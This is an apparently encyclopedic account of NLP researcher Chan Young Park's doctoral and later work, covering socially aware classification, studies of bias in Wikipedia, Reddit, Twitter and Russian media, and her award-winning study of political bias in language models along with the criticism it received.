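# Chan Young Park: doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon and later career

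## Education, the Tsvetkov group and the doctoral thesis, 2013–2024

Chan Young Park is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of computer systems that handle human language. She became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2026, after a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and two postdoctoral posts. Her best-known work, a study of political bias in language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), won a best paper award at the 2023 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). An earlier study of Wikipedia biographies won an award from the Wikimedia Foundation. Most of her research starts from the observation that a sentence's meaning depends on who writes it, to whom and where, but NLP systems are usually given only the sentence. Chanyoung Park of KAIST, a Korean university, is a different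 researcher.

### Education and internships

Park earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in the School of Integrated Technology at Yonsei University in South Korea. Her UT Austin faculty profile, *Chan Park*, lists the bachelor's from March 2013 to February 2016 and the master's from March 2016 to May 2018. Her online CV also lists an internship from July to November 2017 in Seoul at Naver Clova AI, part of the Korean internet company Naver. She worked there on dialog state tracking, keeping a running record of what the user of a conversational system has asked for so far.

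In the summer of 2018, Park interned at Adobe Research in San Jose, building models that split text into segments. She returned the next summer to work on generating instructions and recipes. Her last internship, at Facebook AI from May to September 2021, was the closest to her eventual thesis. She trained language models for personalized sentiment classification, which uses some knowledge of the individual involved to classify a text as positive or negative.

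Park did her PhD under Yulia Tsvetkov at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh from August 2018 to August 2024. Their first joint paper, in 2019, was about machine translation, and they turned to social questions later.

### The Tsvetkov group and its move to Seattle

Tsvetkov's group, TsvetShop, combines machine learning with linguistics and the social sciences. Much of its work aims to detect bias and manipulation too subtle for ordinary hate-speech filters. Tsvetkov joined the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science after four years on the Carnegie Mellon faculty, according to the university's profile *NLP for all* (April 2022). The profile dates the move to "last July", meaning July 2021, three years into Park's doctorate.

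Park stayed enrolled at Carnegie Mellon while working in Seattle. Tsvetkov kept an adjunct post at the Language Technologies Institute, and the group had members at both universities. In spring 2024 Park's homepage still described her as a Carnegie Mellon PhD candidate, "currently at University of Washington as a visiting PhD student". Her papers from these years therefore carry a Carnegie Mellon affiliation even where she did the work in Seattle.

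Four coauthors recur in Park's doctoral work. Anjalie Field was also Tsvetkov's student at Carnegie Mellon and shared first authorship with Park on papers about Wikipedia, Twitter and Russian media. Field finished her PhD in 2022 and went to Stanford as a postdoc, according to her Stanford profile, *Anjalie Field*. She is now an assistant professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Anjalie Field*.

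Sachin Kumar started at the institute in 2017, a year before Park. Like Park, he moved to the University of Washington, where he was a visitor for the last two years of his PhD, according to his homepage. He defended in August 2023, spent a year at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and has been an assistant professor at Ohio State University since August 2024.

Julia Mendelsohn, a collaborator from outside the group, was a doctoral student at the University of Michigan when she and Park studied rule-breaking on Reddit and, later, wartime Russian media. According to Mendelsohn's CV (2026), she received her PhD in 2024 and joined the University of Maryland as an assistant professor in 2025. Shangbin Feng belongs to the Seattle half of the group and is first author of the award-winning paper on political bias. NVIDIA's *Shangbin Feng* describes him as a PhD student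 under Tsvetkov, and the University of Washington lists him among its outgoing doctoral students.

### The argument of the thesis

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict words, and can then write or classify text. Pretraining is the first, general round of that learning. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further for one task. A downstream task is a practical use of the trained model, such as detecting hate speech or sorting reviews into positive and negative.

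In the thesis *Socioculturally Aware Language Technologies* (2025), Park argues that NLP models overlook the influence of social context on language. The thesis covers three kinds of context: the culture a text comes from, the community it appears in, and the person who writes or reads it. Park develops ways to measure each kind and to build it into datasets and models, then tests whether the models become more accurate and less biased.

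In her *Research Statement*, written when she was looking for a faculty post, Park argues that today's models give the most average answer for the most average person. This does no harm for a question like "What is 1+1?", but how much to tip in a restaurant varies by country, and good advice on visiting Saudi Arabia depends on the traveller's gender, sexuality and background. Most training text lacks such facts because people rarely write down what everyone in the conversation already knows. Park concludes that larger models will not be enough and that developers have to supply the missing context directly.

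That last step is the most disputable. A larger model can infer a good deal about a writer from topic and style, so it may recover part of what the text omits. But Park mostly studied one-line forum comments, which contain much less of this information.

The sources give different dates for the end of her PhD. The thesis record is dated 18 December 2024, and the file went online in March 2025, but the Texas profile and the CV both give August 2024 as the end date. The CV also lists a postdoctoral position starting that September. Most likely, she completed the doctorate in August and the December date reflects when the paperwork was processed.

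### A worked example: the Gen-Z classifier

Park writes that a Reddit comment such as "Go get it, girl!" may be empowering when addressed to a woman but sarcastic when addressed to a man. A classifier given only the text of the comment has to label both cases the same way.

Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2024), in *Gen-Z*, offered a way round this that needs no training examples (the "Z" is for "zero-shot", the usual term for that). Normally a classifier takes the text and asks which label is most probable. Gen-Z takes each label in turn and asks how probable the text would be if that label were true. Call the text x and the label y. Bayes' rule connects the two questions:

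p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so it cannot affect the ranking. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, p(y) doesn't affect it either, and the best label is the one that makes the text most probable.

Context now has a natural place to go. Let u and v stand for facts such as the gender of the writer and of the reader. The method writes the label and these facts out as an ordinary sentence z, the label description. Because results can swing wildly with the wording, it uses several paraphrases of each description and adds up the probabilities:

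predicted label = the y with the largest Σ p(x | z), summed over all descriptions z of y, u and v

The language model computes each p(x | z) by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the text, each given the description and the words before it.

One description of the Reddit comment is "The Reddit comment written by a woman empowers the addressed woman". In a second description, the writer and reader are the same, but the comment disempowers the reader. If "Go get it, girl!" is twice as probable after the first description as after the second, and the paraphrases agree, the label is "empowering". When the reader is a man, both descriptions change, so the model recomputes both probabilities, and the comment may be more probable after the second description.

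Earlier research suggested that a few solved examples in a prompt mainly indicate the topic and format. Kumar and his coauthors reasoned that a plain statement of the topic could replace these examples and avoid the instability that comes from choosing and ordering them.

They wrote one description per label by hand, had ChatGPT produce 20 paraphrases of each, and checked the paraphrases themselves. They ran each test ten times, each time with a different sample of up to ten paraphrases. They tested six families of openly available models. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters or any training beyond pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about today's far larger chat models. Park counts 18 tasks in the statement. The paper gives 18 in one place and 19 in others, and its results tables cover 19, of which 17 are on sentiment, topic, emotion and hate speech and two depend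 on personal information.

Most scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of the true cases a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are right. A perfect score is 100. The paper averages F1 over the labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. With GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters, Gen-Z had the best score on 14 of the 17 tasks against other methods that used no examples. Three of those tasks show where the gains came from:

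| Method (GPT-J) | Film reviews (SST2) | Hate speech (HS18) | News topics (AGNews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label given text, no context | 69.5 | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| Probability of text given label, no context | 80.0 | 50.2 | 64.9 |
| The same, with context in the description | 87.1 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| Gen-Z: context and several paraphrases | 91.7 | 62.6 | 77.0 |

Reversing the question produced much of the gain, including about 33 of the 45 points on hate speech. The method in the first row is a weak baseline, though, since a standard correction for labels that are already common phrases raises its score to 74.5 on film reviews and 37.2 on hate speech.

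Gen-Z had mixed results against methods that had example texts to work from, although Park writes that it did better than strong baselines of this kind. In the 12-dataset comparison, it came first on all four hate-speech sets and tied for first on one set of product reviews, but the best rival beat it on the other seven. On DBpedia, a set with 14 topics, it scored 80.1 against 92.4, mostly because it confused albums, films and written works. In the body of the paper, Kumar and colleagues describe Gen-Z as "on par" with these methods, which is fairer. Gen-Z's scores were much steadier, typically varying by about a point or less between runs, while one rival's varied by 17 points on a hate-speech set.

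The two personal tasks bear most directly on the thesis. One used TalkUp, a dataset for which Njoo, Park and colleagues (2023) had three people label each of 2,000 Reddit posts as empowering, disempowering or neutral to the reader. The team ran Gen-Z on GPT2-Large, a small model even by the standards of the time. At least for this model, naming the reader's gender helped more than naming the writer's. Gen-Z scored an F1 of 81.1 with no gender information, 81.8 with the writer's gender, 84.8 with the reader's and 85.0 with both.

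The other task was judging whether an email is polite, for which the useful facts were the rater's age and education. Accuracy was 80.1% without them and 83.3% with both. This gain is slightly smaller than the one on TalkUp but more reliable, because the politeness scores varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, compared with 1 to 2.5 points for the empowerment scores.

These improvements are modest, and they may not come entirely from understanding the social situation. A description that names the reader's gender is also more specific, which could help by itself. The assumption that the labels are equally likely is doubtful too, because TalkUp has 962 empowering posts and only 129 disempowering ones, though the team had searched for empowering posts to fill half the dataset. All the data is in English, and gender has only two values. Gender is also a crude stand-in for a relationship,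 since one woman can say "Go get it, girl!" to another sarcastically.

Gen-Z's use of demographic information differs from much fairness research, which removes it from models to protect privacy and to stop them treating groups differently. The paper argues that a description in plain words at least lets users see what the system takes into account, which numbers inside a model do not. It concedes that people might still object to the use of their religion or sexual orientation, or might misstate their details to get the label they want. Park writes in her statement that users should control what information a model has about them. Gen-Z makes that possible in principle, but the experiments did not test it with users.

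### Fellowships

Park credits this work with winning her the K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship, which supports Carnegie Mellon doctoral students working on ethics and computing. The university's pages give different years for the award. *2023-2024 K&L Gates Presidential Fellows* includes her, while *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees* lists her as a 2024–2025 fellow. The second page also lists the other two fellows from her year under 2024–2025, so the difference lies in how it labels the whole group. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the Texas profile dates the award to October 2023 and she had finished her PhD before the 2024–25 academic year began.

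Park held an overseas PhD scholarship from the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies from August 2018 to May 2023. The foundation had already given her an undergraduate scholarship. The University of Chicago named her one of its Rising Stars in Data Science in autumn 2022, and the Asian Deans' Forum chose her for its Rising Stars Women in Engineering programme in August 2023.

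## Studies of bias, norms and emotion in online text, 2019–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, Park and her coauthors released five studies of how people write about and to each other online, covering Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and Russian news media. Tsvetkov coauthored all five, Field four and Mendelsohn two.

### LGBT people in three Wikipedias

In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) asked whether articles about LGBT people differ systematically between languages in how much control their wording gives the people described. For example, the mathematician Alan Turing underwent hormone injections after his prosecution for being gay in 1952. He "accepted" them in the English article, "chose" them in the Spanish one and "preferred" them in the Russian one. The English verb gives him less control than the other two. Park,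 Xinru Yan and Field contributed equally to the paper.

The team scored verbs on three scales that Field, Tsvetkov and others had already used for English: power, agency (how active and in control a person is) and sentiment (how the writer seems to feel about the person). In "The firefighter rescued the boy", the firefighter has high agency and more power than the boy, and the writer probably approves of the firefighter. For each language, the team took 300 common verbs from news text, each in three contexts, and paid three people to label every example. An example counted as positive or negative only if at least two of them agreed.

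Labeling English verbs and translating the list would have been cheaper, so the team tested this approach on 125 Russian and 135 Spanish verbs that had English equivalents. The English agency label differed from the Russian or Spanish one about half the time in both languages.

To score verbs outside this small set, the team trained a classifier on top of XLM, a multilingual language model. Its F1 scores on the three scales were about 42 to 52, which is low for a choice between three labels. Always guessing the most common label scored lower still, at 26 to 30 on similar English data.

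The team then applied the classifier to articles about 1,340 LGBT people who had pages in all three languages. Russian verbs might convey less power than English ones regardless of whom they describe, so the team paired each person with a similar person who was not in the LGBT group, such as Tim Cook with Steve Jobs. The result for each language is the average difference within the pairs.

Articles about LGBT people scored significantly higher than their matches on all three scales in English, and significantly lower on all three in Russian. The Spanish scores were also lower, but only the difference in agency was statistically significant. These results roughly follow surveys from 2014 to 2017, in which the United States scored 7.2 for acceptance of LGBT people and Russia 3.4. Spain's score of 8.1 fits less well, although some editors of the Spanish edition live in Latin American countries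 with lower scores.

The scores are hard to interpret as prejudice. The Russian article on the American activist Cleve Jones reports that he received threats after announcing he had HIV, and that two attackers tried to kill him. The English article omits this. The classifier gave the Russian sentence low power and agency, which is accurate, since Jones was the victim. An article that describes persecution in detail, perhaps out of sympathy, can therefore score lower than one that omits it. Park and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding articles for people to read themselves, which is sensible given how weak the classifier is.

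In the Jones example, the editions differ mostly in which facts they include. Farhan Samir led a follow-up on this problem, with Park as second author. Their paper, *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages*, appeared at the NLP conference EMNLP in 2024 and again used LGBT biographies. *WikiGap* (2025), a project on knowledge gaps between English Wikipedia and other editions, cites that paper. Park also helped The Washington Post in 2020, the year the first study appeared.

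### Matching Wikipedia biographies

The pairing method came from a study that Field led, with Park as second author. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) examined whether Wikipedia's articles about women and racial minorities differ from comparable articles about other people.

Comparing all women's Wikipedia biographies with all men's would show differences even if editors wrote about both in the same way, because the men and women differ in occupation. For example, the words most typical of men's articles include "season", "League" and "club", because Wikipedia has more male than female athletes. When the team compared matched pairs instead, words like "himself" and "wife" replaced these at the top of the list.

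The team started from 444,045 English biographies of living people. For each article about a woman, the algorithm finds the most similar article about a man as follows:

1. It collects the categories that editors have assigned to each article. For Steve Jobs, these include "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc."
2. It gives rare categories more weight. Two "American short story writers" have more in common than two "Living people".
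3. It adjusts for the number of categories. An article with 30 categories overlaps with many others by chance, but dividing by 30 overcorrects and favours articles with very few. The algorithm therefore divides by a number between the article's own count and the average, which is 9.3: divisor = 0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × (number of categories). For 30 categories this gives about 15.5, and for five it gives about 8.
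4. It picks the man whose weighted categories are most similar to the woman's. The same man can be the match for up to ten women.
5. It discards the pair if the two articles share fewer than two categories.

About 40% of the women had no usable match, which left 64,828 pairs. The results therefore don't cover women whose careers have no close male counterpart in the data. For racial groups, the team matched each article with one about an American whose page did not indicate a non-white background.

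| Group | Pairs | Average words (group / matches) | Average languages (group / matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (excluding transgender women) | 64,828 | 669 / 792 | 5.4 / 6.1 |
| African Americans | 8,404 | 943 / 959 | 6.2 / 6.8 |
| Asian Americans | 3,473 | 792 / 854 | 6.0 / 7.1 |
| Hispanic or Latino Americans | 3,813 | 1,017 / 1,027 | 7.5 / 7.6 |

Women's articles were about 16% shorter than their matches and existed in fewer languages. Asian Americans' articles were shorter than those of comparable people, though before matching they were longer than those of other Americans (738 words against 711). African Americans' articles were about as long as their matches but existed in fewer languages.

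Earlier studies had found that Wikipedia articles about women were longer than those about men. Field and colleagues point out that their own study used matching, left out incomplete articles and included only living people, and that Wikipedia keeps changing.

They also suggest that more attention from editors could close the gap, since women's articles averaged 126 edits and the matched articles averaged 147. But the women's articles were about 18 months newer. Dividing average edits by average age gives about 1.14 edits a month for both groups, so some of the gap may exist because the women's articles were started later.

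Comparisons between languages give better evidence about Wikipedia itself, because a person's achievements are the same in every edition. Among 912 pairs available in Spanish, articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, while the articles matched to them averaged 824. The same pairs did not differ significantly in length in English. The gap must come from something about the Spanish edition, which could be bias among its editors or the interests of its readers.

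The team also analyzed race and gender together, which showed a pattern that looking at gender alone would have hidden. Articles about African American women existed in more languages than those about comparable American men outside the racial minority groups, but in fewer than those about comparable women outside these groups.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, gave the paper its Research Award of the Year in 2023. Researchers at the foundation had advised the team on which data and categories to use.

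### Rule-breaking on Reddit

Reddit's communities write their own rules, and moderators remove comments that break them. NLP research on moderation had focused on hate speech and other abuse. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), which Park wrote as first author with Mendelsohn and colleagues, covers the wider range of rules that moderators enforce.

Their dataset, NormVio, has 52,012 comments from 3,234 subreddits. Moderators had removed 20,137 of them and left up the rest, which come from the same posts. To identify which rule a removed comment had broken, the team kept only cases where the moderator's reply gave the rule's number or exact words. It then sorted about 25,000 rules into nine types. Incivility and hate speech accounted for only 55% of removals, with hate speech a small minority. Many other removed comments broke rules such as those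 on spam, format or staying on topic.

The team trained a separate classifier for each type, using BERT, an early language model from Google. Some versions received only the comment, while others also received the earlier conversation, the name of the subreddit, or both.

The best model reached an average F1 of 78.64. Park's research statement and the paper both report a relative gain of nearly 50% over models without context, which implies a baseline of about 53. The baselines include Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is, and a classifier trained only on incivility and hate speech. Neither is suited to detecting violations such as a misplaced link, so some of the gain probably comes from training on the right kinds of violation. The incivility results are a fairer test of context because the baselines can detect incivility. Adding the subreddit's name raised F1 on incivility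 by 8 points.

These classifiers did not receive the rules themselves, but those that received the subreddit's name could learn from the training examples which rules its moderators usually cite. For example, a user of r/classicwow, a forum about the game World of Warcraft, called someone a "stupid idiot". The classifier that received only the comment labelled it as harassment. But the subreddit has no separate harassment rule, and the moderator had removed the comment under "Be civil and respectful". The classifier that also received the name gave the right label. Of the 154 false alarms for harassment that the name corrected, 106 were incivility violations, so those comments did break a rule and the name only helped identify which one.

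Earlier conversation helped less consistently, but it could resolve ambiguous cases. For example, a user might ask where to buy a product and then post the link as a reply. The link alone might look like a formatting violation, but the exchange shows that it is spam.

A second set of classifiers received the text of a rule alongside the comment. They can show a user which rule a comment broke, and a single model handles every rule. Park and colleagues tested them by pairing each comment with all the rules of its community, so their scores can't be compared with the first set's to determine whether giving a model the rule text works better than giving it the name. Extra context helped these models less, which suggests that the rule text already contained some of the same information.

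The biggest limitation of using names is that they only help with communities the model has already learned about, so they would help little with a new subreddit or one that has just rewritten its rules. Rule text should transfer better, but the team split its comments at random and did not test the models on unseen communities. Park later built ValueScope, a successor to NormVio.

### Emotion in Black Lives Matter tweets

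In *An analysis of emotions and the prominence of positivity in #BlackLivesMatter tweets*, published in PNAS, Field, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the emotions in 34.1 million tweets about the protests that followed George Floyd's death in May 2020. The tweets were posted between late May and the end of June. Nobody had already labelled them, whereas Reddit's moderators had in effect labelled the data for NormVio. The journal lists Field first, but Park's CV lists Park first because the two of them and Antonio Theophilo contributed equally.

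Ready-made tools do poorly on this kind of text. The simplest count words from a fixed list. EmoLex, a widely used list, associates "police" with trust and positive feelings as well as fear, which is badly wrong for posts about protests against police brutality. Classifiers trained on labelled text are usually better, but they also learn associations that may not hold for a new topic. A tool that overestimates anger would reinforce the stereotype of Black protesters as angry and violent.

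The team adapted BERT in three steps. First, they continued its pretraining on unlabelled protest tweets by hiding words and training the model to fill them in. Next, they trained it to recognise emotions using two existing datasets, one of 58,000 Reddit comments and one of 15,000 tweets about hurricanes. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 300 protest tweets that volunteers had labelled. The last step improved the results greatly, and using all three gave the best results overall. The model was still unreliable for surprise and sadness, so the paper concentrates on anger, disgust and positivity.

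Anger was the most common emotion throughout, appearing in more than 40% of tweets. Tweets with hashtags supporting the movement expressed positivity more often, and anger and disgust less often, than tweets with opposing hashtags. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers study social media to understand roles of optimism and hope*, Field says that the prevalence of positive emotions "jumped out at us".

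Positivity here includes approval as well as hope and pride, so a tweet endorsing the movement might count as positive even if it is also angry. In a hand-labelled sample, about 83% of tweets with supportive hashtags did support the movement, but only 29% of all supportive tweets had those hashtags, so the result applies to people who publicly joined the campaign. Other supporters may have written differently.

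The team also compared tweets with two databases of protests. States where a larger share of tweets was positive tended to have more protests per county, with a correlation of 0.48 in both databases. For cities the correlations were 0.23 and 0.26. The two measures therefore share about 23% of their variation across states and 5 to 7% across cities. Anger correlated negatively with protests in both comparisons.

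These correlations compare places, so they can't show that hope led people to protest. People may have posted positive tweets after a good march. Places with many supporters of the movement would also tend to have both more protests and more positive tweets, whatever people's reasons for marching. The team could match only about 21% of users to a state and 12% to a city. Field and colleagues chose not to study whether emotions came before protests, partly because a way of predicting protests could help people suppress them.

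*Podcasts as a Medium for Participation in Collective Action* (2025) provides some support for the finding from a different medium, linking positive emotions to participation in Black Lives Matter and finding no positive link for anger.

### Russian media in wartime

The tweet study adapted its model with 300 hand-labelled examples, but researchers studying a new crisis may have none and may not know what to look for. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Information Manipulation Detection*, tested existing NLP tools on Russian media from before and during the invasion of Ukraine. Park, Mendelsohn and Field contributed equally. On their conference poster, Park and colleagues answered "Kind of!" to the question of whether such tools can help people understand manipulation in an emerging crisis.

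Their dataset, VoynaSlov, has more than 38 million posts from Twitter and VKontakte, a Russian social network. Only about 800,000 are by news outlets, 23 state-affiliated outlets and 20 independent ones. The rest are comments and public tweets about the war. The team looked for three effects from communication research: agenda setting (influencing which topics people consider important), framing (influencing how they understand a topic), and priming, which the paper defines broadly as the effect of both on the audience.

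To study agenda setting, the team compared how much state-affiliated and independent outlets covered the war, and two standard methods gave opposite results. Topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, suggested that state-affiliated outlets covered it more. Counts of words such as "war" and "operation" suggested that independent outlets did, and the team's own reading of sample posts supported this. The results probably differed because one of the "war" topics included the names of the two breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine and so may have captured mainly pro-Russian coverage, a problem that topic modeling has no built-in way to detect.

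The clearest result on framing came from comparing the use of two words. Once the invasion began, independent outlets mostly wrote "war", while state-affiliated outlets preferred the official "operation". The researchers already knew to look for those words, so to find framing more generally, they trained a classifier on American news articles that experts had labelled with 15 frames, such as morality or public opinion. Its F1 was 67.5 on articles about the issues it had trained on, 50 to 53 on a new American issue, and 33.5 on the Russian posts, which the team had translated into English.

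Priming was even harder to study. Posts with videos or certain frames got more likes and shares, but likes and shares don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and some of the accounts may have been fake. Tracking individual users would give better evidence, but it could expose them to a government that has arrested people over their posts. Research into which propaganda works could also help propagandists.

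These tools find differences in coverage, and someone who knows the context has to judge whether those differences are deliberate manipulation. VoynaSlov also covers only Russian media, which limits the comparisons researchers can make with it. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) notes this limit and adds news from Ukraine, the United States, Britain and China.

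## Political bias in language models: the 2023 award-winning study and its sequel

Park's studies of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter measured bias in human-written text. Language models learn from the same kinds of text, so they may also pick up its political leanings. To examine this, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured the political leaning of existing models, trained two of them further on partisan text, and checked whether the slanted versions made different mistakes when detecting hate speech and misinformation.

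Shangbin Feng was the first author and Park the second, followed by Yuhan Liu, an undergraduate at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, and Tsvetkov. The ACL's record of the paper lists a Best Paper Award, one of several given that year. The Allen School's *Can AI take a joke?* (2023) reports another for a study of whether AI models understand New Yorker cartoons.

### Placing models on the political compass

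The political compass test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". People can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers then gives two scores:

(answer 1, …, answer 62) → (social score, economic score), each between −10 and 10

Negative scores are liberal on the social axis and left-wing on the economic one. Positive scores are conservative and right-wing.

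The team had to turn each language model's output into one of the test's four answers. Models like BERT fill in missing words, so the team gave them each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most probable words for the blank. They added up the probabilities of supportive words ("agree", "endorse") and of opposing words ("disagree", "oppose"), then rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. A gap of more than 0.3 counted as a strong opinion. For example, totals of 0.36 for and 0.24 against become 0.6 and 0.4, which gives "agree", while totals of 0.42 and 0.18 become 0.7 and 0.3, which gives "strongly agree".

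Models like GPT write text instead. The team prompted each one to respond to every statement ten times, and a second model, the stance detector, classified whether each response agreed with the statement. The team dropped responses on which the detector was less than 90% confident and averaged the rest.

Three graduate students checked 110 responses by hand. The detector was right on 97% of the 80 responses that took a clear stance, but the other 30 had no clear stance. For instance, given a statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 wrote about the diversity of women entrepreneurs. The confidence cut-off removes many such responses. It probably removes many clear ones too, since the detector's average confidence on those was only 0.90.

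The 14 models fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. BERT and its variants were more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because early models learned largely from books and later ones from more liberal web text, though human feedback may also have shaped the newer GPT models. The models were further from the centre on social issues (2.97 points on average) than on economic ones (0.87).

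### Training on partisan text

Existing models differ in many ways besides their training text, so comparing them can't show where a political leaning comes from. For the second step, the team continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts sorted the same way. The team chose established media sources because it wanted to know whether respectable text could also cause bias. It also used a classifier to remove potentially hateful content, to avoid creating hateful models.

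The models generally shifted in the direction of the text's political leaning, left or right. In the largest shift the paper highlights, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. The team suspects the difference arises because Reddit users argue more about social issues and newspapers report more on the economy.

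The team also split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign of growing polarization. But the later Reddit collections were also larger, which may explain part of the difference. The left-leaning one had about 558,000 posts, compared with 238,000 in the earlier period.

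Training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push it towards the extremes of the scale. But the team warned that others might still find a way to build a highly partisan model, and decided not to release its own most partisan versions.

### Effects on hate speech and misinformation detection

In the third step, the team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four slanted versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. The five models differed only in the partisan text. The table gives F1 scores on two versions of a hate-speech dataset and on a set of news items that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The last row combines the four slanted models.

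| Version of RoBERTa | Hate speech (identity) | Hate speech (demographic) | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.15 | 83.79 | 88.37 |
| Left-leaning news | 81.44 | 83.53 | 88.15 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 81.77 | 83.82 | 87.25 |
| Right-leaning news | 80.66 | 82.76 | 85.69 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 80.19 | 83.28 | 85.05 |
| All four slanted versions | 83.57 | 86.16 | 90.50 |

The individual models differed by less than two points on hate speech. The gaps were wider on misinformation, where the right-leaning versions scored about three points below the original.

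The paper focuses mainly on differences between groups, which overall scores can hide. Feng and colleagues report that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate speech against white people and men. They also report that, when detecting misinformation, models of each leaning were stricter with the other side's media. The selected results below match accuracy, the percentage of items the model judged correctly.

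| Further training | Hate: Black people | Hate: white people | Hate: men | News: CNN | News: NPR | News: Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 | 87.57 | 89.61 | 93.10 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 | 84.86 | 92.21 | 89.66 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 | 89.19 | 90.91 | 88.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 | 90.81 | 84.42 | 91.95 |

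Both left-leaning models scored higher than both right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech against Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latino people and against women, usually by one or two points. For hate speech against men, one right-leaning model had the best score and the other had the worst.

The misinformation results are less regular. CNN fits the stated pattern, but on NPR, which the paper classes as left-leaning, the left-leaning Reddit model did best and the right-leaning Reddit model did worst. On Fox, the right-leaning Reddit model beat the left-leaning one. These comparisons also rest on small test sets. The published percentages are consistent with 77 items for NPR and 87 for Fox, so the widest gap on NPR is a difference of six items.

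The appendix also complicates the hate-speech result. The right-leaning Reddit model caught 87.4% of the hateful posts about Black people, while the left-leaning news model caught 84.7%. The Reddit model scored lower overall because it raised more false alarms. Only 76.4% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 82.4% for the news model. It also caught the largest share of hateful posts about Muslims, Jews and women. Feng and colleagues warn that a slanted filter could expose some groups to more abuse, but for these groups the right-leaning Reddit model would mainly have removed more harmless posts.

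The paper's main remedy, combining models with different leanings, raised F1 by 1.8 to 2.4 points over the best slanted model on each task. Combining several models often helps even when they have no political differences, because their random errors partly cancel out. The team compared the combination only with single models, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the variety of viewpoints. Park later worked on Modular Pluralism, another way of combining models with different perspectives.

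### Press coverage and Park's statements

MIT Technology Review covered the study on 7 August 2023 in *AI language models are rife with different political biases*. The article quotes a blog post where OpenAI called any political bias left after its review process a bug. Park disagreed: "We believe no language model can be entirely free from political biases." She also said that outsiders can't tell why models lean different ways, because companies don't share details of their data and training.

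In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Feng, Park and Tsvetkov say the study found that no language model can be unbiased. The experiments can't establish this, because they measured 14 models and future models could differ. They do show that removing hateful text from the training data is not enough to prevent a political leaning.

Park also told MIT Technology Review that companies should be more aware of how these biases affect their products: "There is no fairness without awareness." The Allen School attributes almost the same words to Tsvetkov, and both may have used the line.

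Another study of political bias, in which Park was not involved, came out the same summer. Researchers from the University of East Anglia and Brazil found that ChatGPT's answers often favoured the Democrats in the United States and Labour in Britain, as Communications of the ACM later reported. Their study examined ChatGPT's answers, while Park's also traced how training text affected classifiers.

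### Criticism and later measurements

Ruibo Liu, a DeepMind researcher, pointed out to MIT Technology Review that the team could carry out the second and third steps only on old and fairly small models. He wanted to know whether the results held for the latest models, but academics could not retrain ChatGPT or GPT-4. Soroush Vosoughi of Dartmouth College objected that models make things up, so their answers may not reflect any settled internal state.

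Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the second concern in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 papers that had given language models the political compass test, and ten of these forced the models to pick one of the four answers. When not forced to choose, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a usable answer. In a sample of unusable answers from all ten models, the models said they could not express an opinion in 95% of cases and gave arguments for both sides in 63%.

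Röttger and colleagues note that the 2023 study was one of the two exceptions, because it let models respond freely and classified the responses afterwards. This is only partly true, since the team always scored the fill-in-the-blank models as either agreeing or disagreeing, based only on a comparison of supportive and opposing words.

Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The range across ten wordings was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. The 2023 team had tried seven prompts and several paraphrasing tools, and called the results "moderately stable".

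These changes are larger than the average shifts from partisan training. The comparison is imperfect because the models are different and Park's team kept its wording fixed, but it gives some reason to be cautious about the smaller shifts. The hate-speech and misinformation results don't depend on the compass, because the team grouped those models by their training text.

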